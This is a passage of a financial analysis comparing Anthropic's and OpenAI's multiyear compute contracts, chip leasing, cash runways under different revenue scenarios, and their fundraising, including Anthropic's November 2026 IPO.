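These conditions could help Anthropic if demand for AI fell. Lenders would probably refuse to finance new data centres, some suppliers would then fail to meet their conditions, and Anthropic's future bills would shrink. The same conditions could hurt Anthropic if credit became scarce while customers still wanted more, because it would lose capacity it was counting on. They offer little help before autumn 2027, since only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due by then.

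### From rented capacity to dedicated chips

Anthropic used to rent nearly all of its compute from cloud companies, which bought and installed the chips and ran the data centres. Tully reports that Anthropic now also pays for the chips in some data centres that other companies operate. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, so this could require far more money upfront.

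Most of the change so far, though, is towards leasing chips rather than buying them. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports that the leases Anthropic had signed by June 2026 but not yet started were worth more than 600 times what it spent on property and equipment in the first half of the year. Outside investors pay for the equipment, and Anthropic repays them over several years through its rent. Epoch AI explains that lenders have little evidence of how Anthropic would cope with a downturn, and that Broadcom and Google help to overcome this. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that Broadcom had guaranteed $29 billion of the debt behind one group of chips, which protects the lenders but does not release Anthropic from the rent.

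Under its new approach, which it calls "Anthropic Direct", Anthropic reserves buildings and power early and orders the chips later, when it has a better idea of how much compute it needs. This fits Amodei's argument. If chips and equipment are 80% of the cost, a company that has reserved only the building can still avoid most of the spending. But it has to keep paying for the building. Anthropic has leased about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky for 20 years, with delivery due in late 2027 and early 2028. Its chip leases last about five years, so it will have to fill the site with about four generations of chips, find another tenant or pay for empty space.

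Leasing also makes free cash flow harder to interpret. Accounting rules sometimes treat a lease as a purchase on credit. Most of the rent then counts as repaying debt, which free cash flow excludes. Anthropic could therefore report positive free cash flow in 2028 while paying billions of dollars in chip rent that the figure leaves out.

### Can Anthropic pay the next twelve months' bills?

Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion under its commitments in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for that year, Anthropic would take in $67.8 billion, or $67.2 billion based on the $16.8 billion quarterly figure it first showed investors. That would leave it $2.9 billion or $3.5 billion short before paying its staff.

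Other costs make the gap larger. Anthropic's operating expenses, excluding compute, share-based pay and charges for employees' donations, were about $4.5 billion in the third quarter, or $18 billion a year. It therefore needs roughly $89 billion of revenue over the 12 months to pay all its bills from sales. Revenue would have to grow by about 11% a quarter to reach that total, and it grew by 47% in the third quarter. Anthropic expects growth to slow, but revenue could grow much more slowly and still cover this year's bills.

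Comparing a year's bills with a year's revenue is also somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because some of the money may pay for equipment that it will use for years. But $70.7 billion may be too low. An earlier version of the filing listed a total of $69.8 billion for the same 12 months, and Cape Fear Advisors attributes $45.8 billion of that to long-term contracts. Subtracting those contracts and the $4.3 billion of conditional payments leaves about $20 billion, which is close to what SpaceX would charge until the earliest date Anthropic could leave. The total therefore probably leaves out SpaceX's charges after that date. Keeping the SpaceX capacity until September 2027 would add roughly $15 billion.

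Customers have promised Anthropic much less than it has promised its suppliers. Kahn reports that in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of signed business it had yet to deliver, equal to 15% of its bills for the next year. Anthropic is now offering lower prices to businesses that sign multiyear contracts with minimum spending they cannot cancel. The contracts would make its revenue safer, but the lower prices would reduce its margins.

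The bills get much larger after the first year. Of the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, $70.7 billion is due in the first year, and the rest averages about $117 billion a year. The table shows what would happen if revenue stayed at its third-quarter level or fell by half, with other costs unchanged.

| $ billion a year | October 2026 to September 2027 | Average, October 2027 to December 2030 |
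|---|---:|---:|
| Committed payments | 71 | 117 |
| Other costs paid in cash | 18 | 18 |
| Revenue, if it stops growing | 68 | 68 |
| **Shortfall without growth** | **21** | **67** |
| **Shortfall if revenue halves** | **55** | **101** |

Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments to cover such losses at the end of June, according to Parekh, or $122 billion, according to Tully. The higher figure plus the $79.4 billion, before fees, that Anthropic raised from its share sale in November comes to about $211 billion. That would last until the summer of 2030 if revenue stopped growing, or until the spring of 2029 if revenue halved.

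These dates are rough. Some of the committed payments are under conditional contracts that might lapse, and a company in trouble would also cut staff and other costs. But outages or price cuts could reduce revenue further, and suppliers might demand advance payment from a weaker customer.

Amodei's caution has therefore lasted, but in a different form. Anthropic could still pay its bills for several years if demand fell short, but mainly because it has raised so much money from investors. Because of its contracts, from late 2027 it will need about twice its third-quarter revenue to cover its costs. Without the share sale, its money would run out more than a year earlier.

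Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay training and releasing new models. The delay does not pause these payments, so the company will keep paying for the chips before the new models earn any revenue.

### OpenAI's contracts and options

Most information about OpenAI's contracts comes from its suppliers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic, including deals that set only a maximum. By that count, OpenAI's contracts are worth about 15 times its annualised revenue, and Anthropic's about 10 times.

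OpenAI's largest contracts are with Oracle, for about $300 billion, and Microsoft, for $250 billion. It has also committed about $138 billion to Amazon, judging by Amazon's total for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits 200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* reports that OpenAI added $100 billion of the Amazon commitment in a single increase.

AIStockWire lists no cancellation terms for most of this money, but it is safer to assume that OpenAI has to pay for most of the capacity it has signed for, at least once suppliers deliver it. Anthropic's contracts also looked less rigid before its prospectus described them, and a supplier building data centres for one customer has a strong reason not to let that customer leave for free.

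OpenAI is less firmly committed to other parts of its plan. Altman's $1.4 trillion was a target for building capacity, and it included much more than OpenAI had signed for. OpenAI also wants to use chips made with Broadcom, but The Information reported that Broadcom would not finance their production until Microsoft agreed to buy about 40% of them. Because the deal depends on Microsoft's order, it is not yet firm. If it fell through, OpenAI would not have to pay for the chips, but it would not get them either.

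OpenAI may have considerable room to cut planned spending that isn't yet under contract. Even if every contract on AIStockWire's list fell within the five years of July's $856 billion plan, about $126 billion of the plan would remain unsigned. Cutting all of that without losing revenue would reduce the forecast cash burn from $278 billion to about $152 billion, slightly less than the money OpenAI had available. Losing no revenue is unrealistic, because OpenAI expects the extra compute to bring in sales. The list may also be missing some contracts, but some of those listed probably run past 2030, which would leave more of the plan unsigned.

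OpenAI's suppliers may also be willing to renegotiate. All of Oracle's business on AIStockWire's list comes from OpenAI, so Oracle would probably accept later payments or a smaller order before forcing OpenAI into bankruptcy. But Oracle has its own costs to cover and can't wait indefinitely.

### How long OpenAI's money lasts

OpenAI had $40 billion of cash at the end of 2025 and raised $122 billion in March 2026, for a total of $162 billion. Under the February forecast, that money would run out in December 2028, more than a year before the first year the company expects positive cash flow.

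The table shows this calculation and repeats it with the latest forecast and with weaker sales. In the last row, revenue stays at $50 billion a year and OpenAI still makes the $145 billion of payments it plans for 2027.

| $ billion | Burn in 2026 | Burn in 2027 | Left at end of 2027 | Burn in 2028 | Money runs out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| February forecast | 25 | 57 | 80 | 85 | December 2028 |
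| December forecast for 2026 and 2027 | 45 | 40 | 77 | 85 | November 2028 |
| Revenue doubles in 2027 instead of tripling | 45 | 75 | 42 | 85 | mid-2028 |
| Revenue stops growing | 45 | 95 | 22 | 95 | March 2028 |

If sales stopped growing in late 2026, OpenAI's money would last until about March 2028 and Anthropic's until the summer of 2030. The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI, since its figures include planned spending that it could cancel, while Anthropic's compute figures include only commitments. Even so, OpenAI would have to start cutting spending much earlier. It would need to act well before its cash ran out, because no supplier would keep delivering to a customer with only a few weeks of cash.

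The calculation also assumes that OpenAI receives the whole $122 billion on time. Investors in large funding rounds sometimes pay in stages or attach conditions. Google and Amazon have done this with up to $35 billion of further financing for Anthropic, and Amazon pays its part in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches compute milestones. If $30 billion of OpenAI's money didn't arrive, the date in the February forecast would move from December to August 2028.

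### Raising more money

Both companies can raise more money, but Anthropic has a large advantage. In November 2026 it carried out the biggest initial share sale ever, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion in total. About $2 billion went to existing shareholders who sold shares, and Anthropic received the other $79.4 billion, before fees, for only about 5% of the company.

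Demand for Anthropic's shares grew quickly in the final days before the IPO. On 17 November the company was still planning an offering of only 825 million shares, at a lower price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) reports that trading began at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion. At that price, the shares Anthropic sold would have raised another $27 billion.

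A separate $26 billion share sale to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners depended on the public offering and other conditions. If it went through as planned, it would pay for several more months in the test above. Most of these buyers sell chips or compute, so some of the money will probably return to them. Google's purchase may also bring in less new money than it seems, because the $20 billion Google had separately promised can fall by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside the offering.

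Being a listed company also makes it easier for Anthropic to raise money later. At the opening price, selling another 1% of the company would bring in about $20 billion, enough to cover the first year's shortfall if sales stopped growing. But the share price would almost certainly fall then. If it fell by three-quarters, Anthropic would have to sell 4% to raise the same amount.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 and planned to sell shares that autumn, but postponed the sale. 鲍, citing the Financial Times, gives the official reason as growing public concern about the risks of AI. Some investors said OpenAI doubted the market would value a loss-making company reasonably. Both may be true, but Anthropic's listing weakens the first explanation, because the company sold a record amount of shares in the same season with a prospectus that warned AI could threaten humanity's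 existence.

In September OpenAI was negotiating another private funding round at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more. At that price it could cover all $85 billion of the cash burn forecast in February for 2028 by selling about 7% of the company, so its plan is still feasible. But those talks took place before its annualised revenue stopped growing at about $50 billion. If sales don't recover, OpenAI will have grown more slowly than it promised when it has to raise money in 2027, and investors can now buy shares in Anthropic instead.
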